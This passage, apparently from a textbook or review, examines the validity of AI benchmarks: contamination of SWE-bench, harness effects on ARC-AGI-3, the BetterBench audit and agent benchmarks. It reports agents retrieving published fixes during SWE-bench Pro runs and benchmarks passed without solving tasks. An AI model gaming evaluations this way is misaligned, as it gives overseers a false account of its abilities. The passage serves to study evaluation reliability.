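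Familiarity with a project can be a legitimate skill. A programmer who has used Django for years finds bugs in it faster than a newcomer does. The results with renamed code can't separate this general knowledge from memory of particular fixes.

In *BenchChecker*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) removed the tasks that a model had probably seen and left the rest unchanged. They checked whether the model could complete distinctive snippets from a project, a sign that the project was in its training data, and whether the fix was still in the project's code just before the model's training data ended. Removing the tasks that met both conditions lowered the success rates of the top ten systems on Verified by more than a fifth on tasks estimated to take one to four hours.

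This estimate is rough because Verified has at most 45 such tasks. The remaining tasks may also differ in difficulty, because they include bugs whose fixes the developers later replaced. Wu and colleagues found that the loss shrank from 40% in 2023 to 5% in 2025, which they attribute to newer models generalising better.

### The rise and retraction of SWE-bench Pro

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro. Deng, Da and colleagues at Scale AI had designed it to avoid both faults (*SWE-Bench Pro*, 2025). Its 731 public tasks come from projects with copyleft licences, which require people who distribute altered versions to share them on the same terms. The researchers expected this legal risk to discourage companies from training on the code. They kept another 858 tasks secret and bought the code for 276 more from start-ups. To prevent failures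 like the one in pylint, they had people list the requirements for each task and any function names that the tests needed.

Models did much worse on the start-ups' private code. GPT-5 solved 41.8% of the public tasks and 15.7% of the private ones, and Claude Sonnet 4 solved 42.7% and 9.1%. Deng and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of commercial code. Contamination of the public tasks would also produce a gap, and these scores don't separate the two effects. OpenAI had also found that models recalled some Pro tasks, but less often than Verified tasks, and no model reproduced a complete fix.

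OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) reports that the best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The starting score depends on how the test was run, since Deng and colleagues report scores above 40% for several models from 2025.

OpenAI then audited SWE-bench Pro. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. Investigators using AI agents judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of the public set. Software engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. Some tests required details that the task descriptions didn't state, and some descriptions were incomplete or misleading. Other tests were so loose that an incomplete fix could pass. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

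Models can pass some of the tasks counted as broken. The best model's score of 80.3% means it passed 587 tasks. If 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, so it must have passed at least 56 broken ones, or at least 105 by the engineers' count. Loose tests explain some of these passes, but the investigators found only about 30 tasks with loose tests. On the others, the model may have guessed what the tests required, remembered the fix or found it during the evaluation.

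Outsiders can't check which explanation is right for which task. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) points out that OpenAI published its conclusion but not its verdicts on individual tasks. It also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both acknowledged signs of memorisation on Pro in footnotes to their model announcements. Anthropic left the suspicious tasks out of its main scores for Claude Opus 4.7, according to *SWE Atlas* (2026).

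### Finding the fix during the test

An agent with internet access may be able to look up the published fix, even if the fix was kept out of its training data. Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that Claude Opus 4.8's score on SWE-bench Pro fell from 87.1% to 73.0% when the software company Cursor cut off access to the web and the project's later history. Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, lost less than one point. Cursor has an interest in the comparison because it sells a rival model, Composer 2.5, but that model's score fell even more, from 74.7% to 54.0%.

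An AI agent that read the run records judged that Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successes. Those successes are worth about 55 points, but the score fell by only 14, so the model could apparently have solved roughly three quarters of these tasks without retrieving the fix. Scale AI found something similar with a frontier model that had copied published fixes in 351 tasks. With GitHub blocked, the model still solved 237 of them, or about two thirds.

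Scores also depend on the harness, the software that supplies a model's prompts, tools and memory during a test. For *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety ran several models in one simple harness and blocked access to the published fixes. GPT-5.4 scored 50.5%, compared with the 57.7% that OpenAI had reported, and its smallest version scored 37.4% instead of 52.4%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.7%, slightly above the 53.4% that Anthropic had reported. A difference of a few points between two companies' reported scores may therefore reflect their harnesses more than their models.

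The problem extends beyond SWE-bench. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, obtained high scores on eight agent benchmarks without solving the tasks.

### Repaired tasks and newly written ones

Scale AI has since repaired its benchmark. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) changed or removed 480 of the 731 public tasks, about half of them because of defects in the grading software or the test environment. They also cut off internet access and graded every solution in a fresh copy of the project. On the remaining 642 tasks, Claude Opus 5 scores 99.4%, and the weakest of the eleven systems tested scores 87.2%.

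The repairs give direct evidence that faulty tasks had lowered scores. In one task, an agent must list the applications on a Mac. The hidden test required the name "Sample", but the original instructions led agents to write "Sample.app". After the engineers added an instruction to remove the ending, all five systems they tried solved the task. They report that, of 27 tasks with repaired instructions, every earlier set-up had failed 18, and all the frontier systems now solve 15.

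The 99.4% probably overstates Opus 5's ability somewhat. Part of the search for faults started from tasks that Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 had failed, so it was more likely to find faults that had lowered those two models' scores. To avoid making the tasks too easy, the engineers checked each repaired instruction by having someone who had seen neither the original task nor the fix solve the task from the new text. Dan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out memorisation, because the fixes are older than the models.

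Some evidence suggests that agents can succeed without reproducing a memorized fix. *SWE Atlas* uses new task descriptions that experts wrote for existing open-source code. It compared successful solutions with the original ones in two kinds of task, restructuring code and writing tests, and found them too different to have been recalled word for word. A model could still have remembered the idea behind a solution and written it differently.

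Newer benchmarks use problems that have never had a public solution. Experts wrote the 100 tasks in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, and its makers keep 76 of them private. This is a stronger safeguard against contamination than most of those that the BetterBench audit of 24 benchmarks checks for. However, it also makes faults harder for outsiders to find. They found many of the faults in SWE-bench because they could read its tests, which they can't do for the private tasks.

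## ARC-AGI, a benchmark built from unfamiliar tasks

Keeping questions private stops a model from memorising the answers, but the model can still do well if the private questions closely resemble ones it trained on. ARC-AGI, originally called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, is meant to prevent this by giving every task its own rule. The AI researcher François Chollet introduced it in 2019 alongside a paper that defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills. He later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark and has released two more versions.

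### A rule to learn from a few examples

In the first two versions of ARC-AGI, each task is a puzzle made of coloured grids, up to 30 cells on a side. The solver sees a few pairs of input and output grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new input. Language models receive the grids as numbers, with a digit for each colour. In this invented puzzle, 0 is an empty cell and slashes separate the rows.

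| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 2 0 3 / 0 0 0 / 0 5 0 | 0 0 0 / 0 0 0 / 2 5 3 |
| Example 2 | 4 0 0 / 0 0 6 / 1 0 0 | 0 0 0 / 4 0 0 / 1 0 6 |
| Test | 0 7 0 / 0 8 0 / 9 0 0 | ? |

The coloured cells fall to the bottom. The second example, unlike the first, shows that cells in the same column stack, so the answer is 0 0 0 / 0 7 0 / 9 8 0.

The real puzzles also need only basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people take an average of about 30 seconds to solve a version 1 puzzle and about 300 seconds to solve a version 2 puzzle. Official scores come from hidden puzzles.

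### Practice on similar puzzles

In the first competition, in 2020, the winning program solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by searching through combinations of handwritten operations. Language models did poorly until OpenAI's first reasoning models arrived in late 2024. Version 2 followed in March 2025 with puzzles that take more steps of reasoning. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) explains that its designers also aimed to make the puzzles harder to solve by brute-force search. OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0% on version 2 in May 2025, and the company's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% in July 2026.

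The foundation believes models now do well on both versions partly because they were trained on similar puzzles, whether or not their developers intended this. A developer can have a model invent and solve puzzles, check the solutions with a program, then train the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers. After millions of such puzzles, few of the hidden test puzzles will have a rule unlike any in the training data. A model trained this way might have seen hundreds of puzzles with falling cells, so it could recognise the rule in the table above instead of learning it from two examples.

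This can happen without contamination. The score would still be a fair estimate of accuracy on puzzles from the same source, but it would have less construct validity, because the test is supposed to measure how well a system learns an unfamiliar rule.

As evidence, *ARC-AGI-3* quotes the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on one puzzle. The model called colour 3 green and colour 6 magenta, which matches the benchmark's usual colour code, although the prompt didn't mention ARC-AGI or explain the code. The model had almost certainly trained on ARC-AGI material. But people have discussed the public puzzles online since 2019, so some familiarity is expected, and knowing the colours doesn't show how much that training raised the model's score.

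The winner of the 2025 competition used a 4-billion-parameter model, trained partly on artificial puzzles, and scored 24% on version 2, eight times o3's score. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on that year's public leaderboard. A model that small can't have much general knowledge, so practice on the format is probably enough to solve a good share of the puzzles.

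### Games without instructions

Version 3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small turn-based games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls or how to win. In one game, one action rotates a container and another pours paint, and the player has to line up the container to copy a small target picture. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

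There are 25 public games and 110 hidden ones. The foundation tests commercial models on 55 of the hidden games through their makers' servers, which carries a small risk of leaking them, and keeps the other 55 for its competition. It made the hidden games harder than the public ones and based them largely on different mechanics, so practising on the public games should help less. In versions 1 and 2, the hidden puzzles were much more like the public ones.

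The scoring is new too. For each level, the foundation compares the number of actions the system took, a, with a human baseline, h:

level score = (h/a)²

Unfinished levels score zero, and caps limit the credit for beating the human baseline. A game's score is the average of its level scores, weighted by level number, so the weights in a five-level game add up to 15. A system that finishes only the first level of such a game, using five times as many actions as the baseline, gets (1/5)² × 1/15, or about 0.27%. A system that finishes all five levels with twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%.

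The foundation says humans can solve 100% of the games because it kept only those in which at least two of the ten people who tried them finished every level. But OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's records that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

### The leading models of March 2026 on both versions

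The models that led on version 2 in March 2026 scored almost nothing on version 3. The version 2 scores below come from AI Stats' *ARC-AGI-2*, a third-party list with some implausible entries for older models, and the version 3 scores come from the foundation.

| Model | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 77.1% | 0.40% |
| GPT-5.4 | 73.3% | 0.20% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.2% | 0.50% |

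The differences within the last column mean little. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the scores first published in March, when Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.25%, behind the other two. The human baseline was then the second-best of ten players. The foundation's April revision uses a player near the middle of those who completed the level, an easier standard.

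The fall of about 70 points can't show how sensitive the models were to small shifts, because version 3 changed the task. The player gets no worked examples, has to discover the goal and must remember what happened over many moves. A correct solution can also score close to zero if it takes too many actions. The fall therefore measures something different from the 11 to 14 points that classifiers lost on the new ImageNet photographs, where the task stayed the same and only the images were new.

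The comparison limits what we can conclude from the version 2 scores. If the 77% score had reflected a general ability to learn unfamiliar rules, some of that ability should have carried over to the games. On this reading, models that score high on one version still have a weakness that shows up only when they are tested on the next.

The models' errors give this reading some support. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes the foundation's study of 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which both scored below 1%. The models repeatedly mistook new games for familiar ones such as Tetris, Frogger or Pong. GPT-5.5 took one game for Breakout because it seemed to have bricks at the top and a paddle, and wasted its moves on that theory. By its sixth move in the paint game, Claude Opus 4.7 had noticed that it could rotate the container and pour,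 but it never combined the two. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* explains that the foundation had AI coding tools search the models' reasoning for mistakes, so the evidence is somewhat indirect.

Many models released later in the year still scored far lower on version 3 than on version 2. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Inkling 2 Small at 81.7% on version 2 and 2.55% on version 3, and a variant of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 78.1% and 5.81%.

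### From 0.5% to 62.7% in six months

But the best models improved quickly on version 3. The highest score on the hidden games rose to 1.5% at the start of June with Claude Opus 4.8, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol raised it to 7.8% in July, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% later that month, as ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September. The newest comparable result is 81.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, which Faisal reports from the foundation's December announcement.

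These results support a more favourable reading, that within months models mastered a test designed to defeat memorisation. The foundation had expected that AI systems, even when they finished a game, would need many more actions than people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels when it could keep its earlier reasoning.

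Counting actions leaves out the cost of computing. Astra's run on the hidden games at that setting cost $17,332, or about $315 per game. The foundation paid its human testers about $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 for each one they finished.

Training on similar games could also explain some of this progress. A program can check whether a player has won a game, so developers could generate thousands of similar games and train on the successful runs. The foundation calls this "domain-specific overfitting" and says it discounts such gains as far as it can, but it can't inspect a company's training data. The differences between the public and hidden games make overfitting to particular games unlikely, but they protect less against general training in exploring small grid worlds.

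Both readings could be true, since the version 2 scores of March 2026 could have been a poor guide to how models handled unfamiliar games, and later models could still have become much better at them. Researchers could find out how much of the improvement came from practice by testing models on games of similar difficulty with a different kind of display and different controls. A model that had learned general methods of exploration should do about as well on these games, while one that had mostly practised the format should do worse. The foundation plans to release version 4 in early 2027, but its tasks are supposed to require new ideas, so low scores could again come from a harder task.

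OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates" version 3, meaning that scores are now too high to separate the best systems. ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone but says "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person. It points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, so they lack the open-endedness of the real world.

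### The same model with a different memory

OpenAI's claim rests on a score of 99.9%, which Astra got on the same day and on the same hidden games as its 62.7%. The difference came from the harness. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, which is the same for every company, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features designed by the model's maker. For Astra, it preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and uses compaction, which shortens a long record so the model can keep using it.

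| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two best-known scores come from different effort settings. At high effort in both harnesses, the gap is 45 points instead of 37. Reasoning effort affected scores little with the adapter but a great deal with the Standard harness, where Astra did better with no reasoning than with low effort. Without hidden reasoning, it may have worked through more of the task in its visible replies, which the harness does carry forward.

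OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with GPT-5.6 Sol. The foundation's harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again on each move. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an interest in this result, but ARC Prize's tests of Astra support it. The discarded reasoning may also have contributed to the poor scores of earlier models, including some in the March comparison.

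Comparisons between models can easily mix scores from the two harnesses. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that many reports, including The Next Web's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness.

Software written specifically for the games can have an even larger effect. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened in the game, and use it to plan. They report a score of 95.35% on the public games with GPT-5.6 Sol, which ARC Prize has not verified. They reran the games on which the model scored below 80 and kept the better result, which would raise the score by itself.

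The foundation doesn't count such results on its official leaderboard because it wants to measure the model, not the people who wrote the software. It hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games and then tried them on the other public games. A harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% in one game but left it at 0% in another. The foundation concludes that such harnesses don't carry over to unseen games. But the game with the large gain was not one of the three it names as targets, so this harness seems to have carried over to some new games and not others.

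General features such as compaction are harder to rule out, because ordinary customers use them too. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts settings that are available to all of a company's customers and weren't developed for the benchmark. He concedes that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but finds this acceptable if the settings and costs are reported clearly. ARC Prize now publishes scores from both harnesses.

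The choice of harness can also change which model comes first. These are the latest scores for three leading models, from Faisal and ARC Prize:

| Model | Standard harness | Higher published score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon got their higher scores with the Provider Adapter, and Claude Fable 5.2 presumably did too. On the Standard harness, Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points and Gemini 4 Argon by 31. In the second column, GPT-6.2 Astra is first, and the three scores are less than three points apart.

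## BetterBench, an audit of 24 benchmarks

ARC Prize published both of Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores and described both set-ups, so readers can see how much the harness mattered. Developers of other benchmarks often provide less information. In *BetterBench* (2024), Reuel and colleagues rated 24 benchmarks on how well their developers designed, built, documented and maintained them. They define a high-quality benchmark as one that is interpretable, usable and clear about its purpose and scope. They didn't run models on new or altered questions, so their results are a different kind of evidence from the falls in accuracy described so far.

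### Where the 46 criteria came from

The team first read the literature on benchmarking in AI and in other fields, such as transistor hardware, environmental science and bioinformatics. Researchers in those fields had run into some of the same problems. A bioinformatics paper recommends updating a benchmark over time so that developers can't overfit to it, and an environmental scientist warns that benchmarks should never be the basis of final decisions. The team then interviewed more than 20 policymakers, AI researchers, model users and developers of models or benchmarks.

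An idea became a criterion only if benchmark developers could act on it and both the team and the interviewees agreed that they should. This ruled out advice that depends on context or is hard for outsiders to check, such as making a benchmark difficult to game. It also ruled out problems that developers can't solve alone or that need more research, including rapid saturation and poor construct validity.

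The 46 remaining criteria follow the stages of a benchmark's life:

| Stage | Number of criteria | Examples of what developers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 14 | Define the ability they test; report how well people do |
| Implementation | 10 | Publish the evaluation code; provide a script that reproduces their results |
| Documentation | 19 | Explain how they collected the data; discuss the benchmark's limitations |
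| Maintenance | 3 | Name a contact person; respond to users' reports of problems |

A fifth stage, retirement, has no criteria because most of the benchmarks were still in use.

Sixteen of the 24 benchmarks, including GSM8K, MMLU, HellaSwag and TruthfulQA, test foundation models, which are large general-purpose models such as GPT-4. The other eight test more specialised systems, for example on medical images or video games. The audit does not cover ImageNet, SNLI, SWE-bench or ARC-AGI.

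Three of the authors first scored the same benchmark, which helped them find and rewrite unclear criteria. At least two authors then scored each benchmark independently before agreeing on a final score. They used only the papers, websites and code that the benchmark's developers had published, so a leak or wrong answer that outsiders discovered did not lower a benchmark's score.

### Scoring one criterion

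For each criterion, developers generally get 15 points for meeting it fully, 10 for meeting it partly, 5 for acknowledging the issue without addressing it, and 0 for doing none of these.

One design criterion concerns input sensitivity, which is how much a model's answers depend on details of the input that shouldn't matter. Suppose that some developers build a benchmark of word problems like the one about Natalia's clips. They would score as follows:

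| What the developers do | Points |
|---|---|
| Give each problem in one wording and don't discuss the issue | 0 |
| Mention that wording might affect the scores, but don't test it | 5 |
| Include some rewordings with the same meaning, but don't say how many there are or how they wrote them | 10 |
| Include several rewordings, and describe their number and design in detail | 15 |

Developers who give every problem in five wordings and explain how they wrote them get 15 points, even if every model fails four of the five versions. This is reasonable, because sensitivity to wording is a fault in the model, and a benchmark should reveal such faults.

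The score for a stage is the average over all the criteria that apply to the benchmark. Reuel and colleagues consider an average of 10 or more reasonably good. They also combine the last three stages into a usability score, in which each stage counts in proportion to its number of criteria:

usability = (n_I·s_I + n_D·s_D + n_M·s_M) / (n_I + n_D + n_M)

Here s is the score for a stage and n is the number of criteria that apply to it. I, D and M stand for implementation, documentation and maintenance. Documentation has 19 of the 32 criteria, so it makes up more than half of the usability score.

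### Low scores for implementation

| Stage, from weakest to strongest | All 24 benchmarks | Foundation-model benchmarks | Other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implementation | 6.2 | 5.5 | 7.5 |
| Maintenance | 9.6 | 9.1 | 10.6 |
| Documentation | 10.1 | 10.3 | 9.9 |
| Design | 10.8 | 10.6 | 11.2 |

Implementation was the weakest stage in both groups. Of the 24 benchmarks, 17 had no easy-to-run script for reproducing the results in the original paper, four had a script for only some of the results, and three had one for all of them. Only three benchmarks had a build status, an automatic sign that the latest version of the code runs.

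The paper's test found no significant difference in average design or usability scores between the two groups of benchmarks, although the project's website, BetterBench, claims statistically significant differences in quality. Across all 24 benchmarks, those with higher design scores tended to have higher usability scores, with a correlation of 0.69.

MMLU had the lowest weighted average, 5.5. GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, scored 11.0. The team's policy brief, *What Makes a Good AI Benchmark?* (2024), gives these figures as 5.0 and 10.9 and describes them as usability scores. When Anthropic announced Claude 3 in March 2024, it reported results on both benchmarks without mentioning any difference in quality.

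These scores mostly reflect code, documentation and upkeep, so they don't show whether MMLU's questions contain more shortcuts or wrong answers than GPQA's. A benchmark can have carefully prepared questions and still be inconvenient to use. MLCommons' *GPQA*, a separate rating, gives GPQA 5.00 for its specification and its dataset but only 3.00 for software, because the benchmark comes without integrated code that people can run.

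### Why small differences need error bars

For 14 of the 24 benchmarks, the developers neither tested a model several times nor reported the uncertainty of its score in some other way. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can get different scores on the same questions. Suppose that two models each take a test three times:

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average |
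|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 74% | 70% | 72% | 72% |
| Model B | 73% | 77% | 75% | 75% |

A developer who ran the test only once would report that model A is a point better. Over three runs, model B is three points better. Even this could be luck. Each model's scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, so the difference between the averages has a standard error of

√(2²/3 + 2²/3) ≈ 1.6 points

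With so few runs, two equally good models would differ by three points or more about 14% of the time.

More runs would show which model does better on these particular questions, but it would take more questions to show whether it also does better on others of the same kind. The research organisation Epoch AI runs GPQA itself to compare with the scores that developers report, and its results have a standard error of about 2 to 3 points. If two models' scores each have an independent standard error of 2.5 points, the 95% interval for the difference extends about 7 points either way, so a lead of 3 or 4 points on GPQA is weak evidence that the leading model is better. Comparing the models question by question can narrow the interval, because both answer the same hard and easy questions.

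When Epoch tests whether a developer's score differs from its own, it uses the standard error of only one of the two scores. With a standard error of 2.5 points, it would count a gap of 4.9 points as significant. If the developer's score is equally uncertain, the gap would have to be about 7 points to be significant. Mirzadeh and colleagues similarly treated the scores on the original GSM8K problems as exact.

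Error bars of this kind account for new questions only if those questions come from the same distribution as the old ones. The ImageNet classifiers lost far more accuracy on the new photographs than chance could explain. A benchmark can therefore get full marks for statistical reporting even if its scores don't predict performance on other data well.

### Benchmarks in government testing

The UK AI Safety Institute's Inspect, a software framework for testing language models, includes both MMLU and GPQA. Reuel and colleagues warn that this could produce misleading evaluations, since governments increasingly rely on such tests when they regulate AI. Officials who use the toolkit need to know how far they can rely on each score, although a benchmark's inclusion doesn't mean that anyone bases a decision on it. In their policy brief, Reuel and colleagues recommend that official guidance state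 clearly that benchmarks vary in quality.

BetterBench also suggests that regulators could require a benchmark to reach a certain audit score before accepting it as proof of compliance. This might improve code and documentation, but the score would be a poor way to decide whether a benchmark suits a particular purpose. The paper itself warns that the assessment provides only "minimum quality assurances".

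### What the audit shows about generalisation

Four of the 46 criteria concern whether a score will carry over to new questions. One is input sensitivity. Rewording a question can expose a model that depends on one phrasing, but it leaves many other shortcuts available. For example, the coding agents that Chen and colleagues tested handled reworded bug reports but did worse when names in the code changed.

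Another criterion asks developers to protect the test data with encryption or a canary string, a unique sequence of characters put in the files so that AI companies can find them and remove them from training data. Reuel and colleagues point out that benchmark developers can't force companies to remove the files. A canary string also fails if someone copies the questions to another website without it.

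Developers can also include a task that checks whether a model has already trained on the test data, but a model that has never seen the questions can still exploit shortcuts in them.

The criterion closest to distribution shift concerns how representative the data is. Developers should explain how they sampled the data, measure how well it covers the people or situations they care about, and discuss possible biases. They can earn all 15 points by describing a narrow dataset honestly. For example, a benchmark of X-rays from one hospital could receive full points, even though a network that scored well on it could fail at another hospital.

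These four criteria have little effect on the final scores. A benchmark that scored zero on all four and got full marks on everything else would have a design score of 13.9 and a usability score of 13.6, far above the 10 the team considers reasonably good.

BetterBench's criteria don't include a partial-input baseline. Developers get points for reporting the score expected from guessing, but that score would not have revealed that a simple classifier could do well on SNLI without using the premise. Chandak and colleagues found a similar problem in HellaSwag, one of the audited benchmarks, with their options-only test.

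The audit therefore does not estimate how many of the 24 benchmarks reward shortcuts, or how far scores would fall on new questions. Good documentation can still help others find out. Recht and colleagues could build a new ImageNet test set because they knew how the original photographs had been gathered and checked. Gururangan and colleagues had access to the instructions given to SNLI's crowd workers, and could trace some of the dataset's word cues to them. Without such records, it is harder to tell whether lower scores on a new test set are due to the questions or the models.

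### Equal weights and easy points

Reuel and colleagues acknowledge several limits of their audit. All criteria within a stage have equal weight, although some take far more work than others and some matter more. Naming a contact person can earn up to 15 points, the same as writing a script that reproduces every result. The usability formula divides the total by about 32, so either one can raise the usability score by about half a point. The four-step scale is also coarse, because a benchmark that barely meets a criterion gets the same 10 points as one that almost fully meets it.

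Some criteria rely on rough proxies. A benchmark gets full marks for its feedback channel if it has no unresolved reports from users, but a lack of reports could mean either that the benchmark works well or that nobody uses it. The team kept this criterion because they considered an imperfect measure of maintenance better than none.

Developers could game the assessment by meeting only the easiest criteria. The team replies that the resulting benchmark would still be better than one that met none. This is a fair defence of using the checklist to improve benchmarks, but it is less convincing as a defence of using the scores to compare them, because a developer who met only the easy criteria could outscore one who had done harder work. The team's rules ask developers not to game the assessment, for example by updating the date of a code check without checking the code.

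The framework covers only public benchmarks and would need changes to cover private ones, such as most of ExpertCrowd-SWE. BetterBench invites developers to submit new benchmarks or ask for a re-assessment. The project description and the paper both give a total of 24 benchmarks.

### Evidence that a benchmark measures what it claims

Reuel and colleagues left out construct validity because judging it would take experts in each benchmark's subject, though it is what most users care about. *Validity*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, describes a model that answers 430 of 500 questions correctly. People treat this score as a measure of a hidden property of the model, which is a stronger claim than a prediction of its accuracy on more questions of the same kind.

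Bean and colleagues examined how benchmark developers justify that step. They searched 46,114 papers from six leading AI conferences for new language-model benchmarks, narrowing them to 2,189 with keywords and then to 522 with GPT-4o mini. Twenty-nine experts then chose 445 for review and recorded how each paper defined, tested and scored the ability it measured.

| What the paper includes | Share of the 445 papers |
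|---|---|
| A definition of what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% |
| A comparison with benchmarks of similar abilities | 35.2% |
| A comparison with human performance | 32.4% |
| A comparison with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |

Of the definitions, 47.8% were for contested concepts, such as "harmlessness", which have many possible definitions or no clear one. Two benchmarks for harmlessness may test quite different things, so a model could do well on one and badly on the other without either score being wrong.

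The 53.4% figure is generous because it counts papers whose authors only suggested that their design captures what users want. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Researchers much more often used exam-style questions or invented situations, and had to assume that success on them would carry over to real work.

Exam questions reused in a benchmark can have regularities that go unnoticed until a model is tested on different questions. Bean and colleagues give the example of the AIME, whose writers choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy because students take it without calculators. A model's score on AIME problems therefore wouldn't predict its accuracy on similar problems with larger numbers, where language models make more mistakes. The exam writers had no reason to worry about this distribution shift, since they were testing students.

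The review recommends measuring such side skills separately. If a test requires answers in a strict format, developers should check how often models get the format wrong, so that they don't mistake a formatting problem for a lack of knowledge. They should also read the wrong answers to see whether models fail because they lack the ability or for an unrelated reason.

The percentages in the review are approximate. Two people reviewed 46 of the papers, and their agreement was only moderate, averaging 0.524 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. For most papers, a single expert made the main judgements. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without submitting them to a conference.

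### Comparing scores across benchmarks

Researchers can also look for evidence of construct validity in the scores themselves. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies two ideas from psychology. Convergent validity means that if several benchmarks measure mathematical reasoning, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the others. Discriminant validity means that these scores should be less closely related to scores on tests of other abilities.

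The simplest model of this kind treats the score on benchmark j as

score_j = λ_j·F + e_j

where F is the hidden ability, λ_j is how strongly the score depends on it, and e_j is everything peculiar to that benchmark. If the scores and F all have a standard deviation of 1 and the e terms are independent, the correlation between benchmarks i and j is λ_i·λ_j. Two maths benchmarks that each have a λ of 0.85 would have a correlation of 0.72.

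A shared shortcut can produce the same correlation. Suppose that both benchmarks are multiple-choice tests whose wrong options have similar flaws, and that some models are better than others at exploiting these flaws. If each score depends on mathematical ability and on this unrelated skill, each with a strength of 0.6, the correlation is again 0.6² + 0.6² = 0.72, although the tests are much worse measures of mathematical ability.

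A history test with the same kind of flawed options could reveal the problem. If ability in history were unrelated to ability in maths, scores on the two tests should be uncorrelated, but the shared shortcut would produce a correlation of 0.36. With real models the result would be harder to interpret, because a larger model is often better at both subjects. Asking for free answers instead of providing options, as Chandak and colleagues did, tests for this shortcut more directly.

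### Agents that pass without doing the task

BetterBench includes only one benchmark with "agent" in its name, AgentBench, although agents are now a major use of language models. Tests for agents are harder to build than multiple-choice tests because they need a working environment and a way to judge whatever state the agent leaves it in, while a multiple-choice test only has to compare a letter with the answer key. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, wrote a checklist for agent tests and applied it to ten popular ones.

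The checklist has three parts, which cover task validity, outcome validity, and how developers report results. A benchmark has task validity if an agent can solve each task exactly when it has the ability the task is supposed to test. It has outcome validity if the grading program records a success exactly when the agent has solved the task. Zhu and colleagues found problems with task validity in seven of the ten benchmarks, with outcome validity in seven, and gaps in the reporting of all ten.

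One of their examples is τ-bench, in which agents handle requests from airline and retail customers. Some requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the right response is to leave the booking unchanged. These make up 38% of the airline tasks. For these tasks, the grading program checks only that nothing has changed, so an agent that does nothing scores 38%. An agent based on GPT-4o that attempted the tasks scored 35%.

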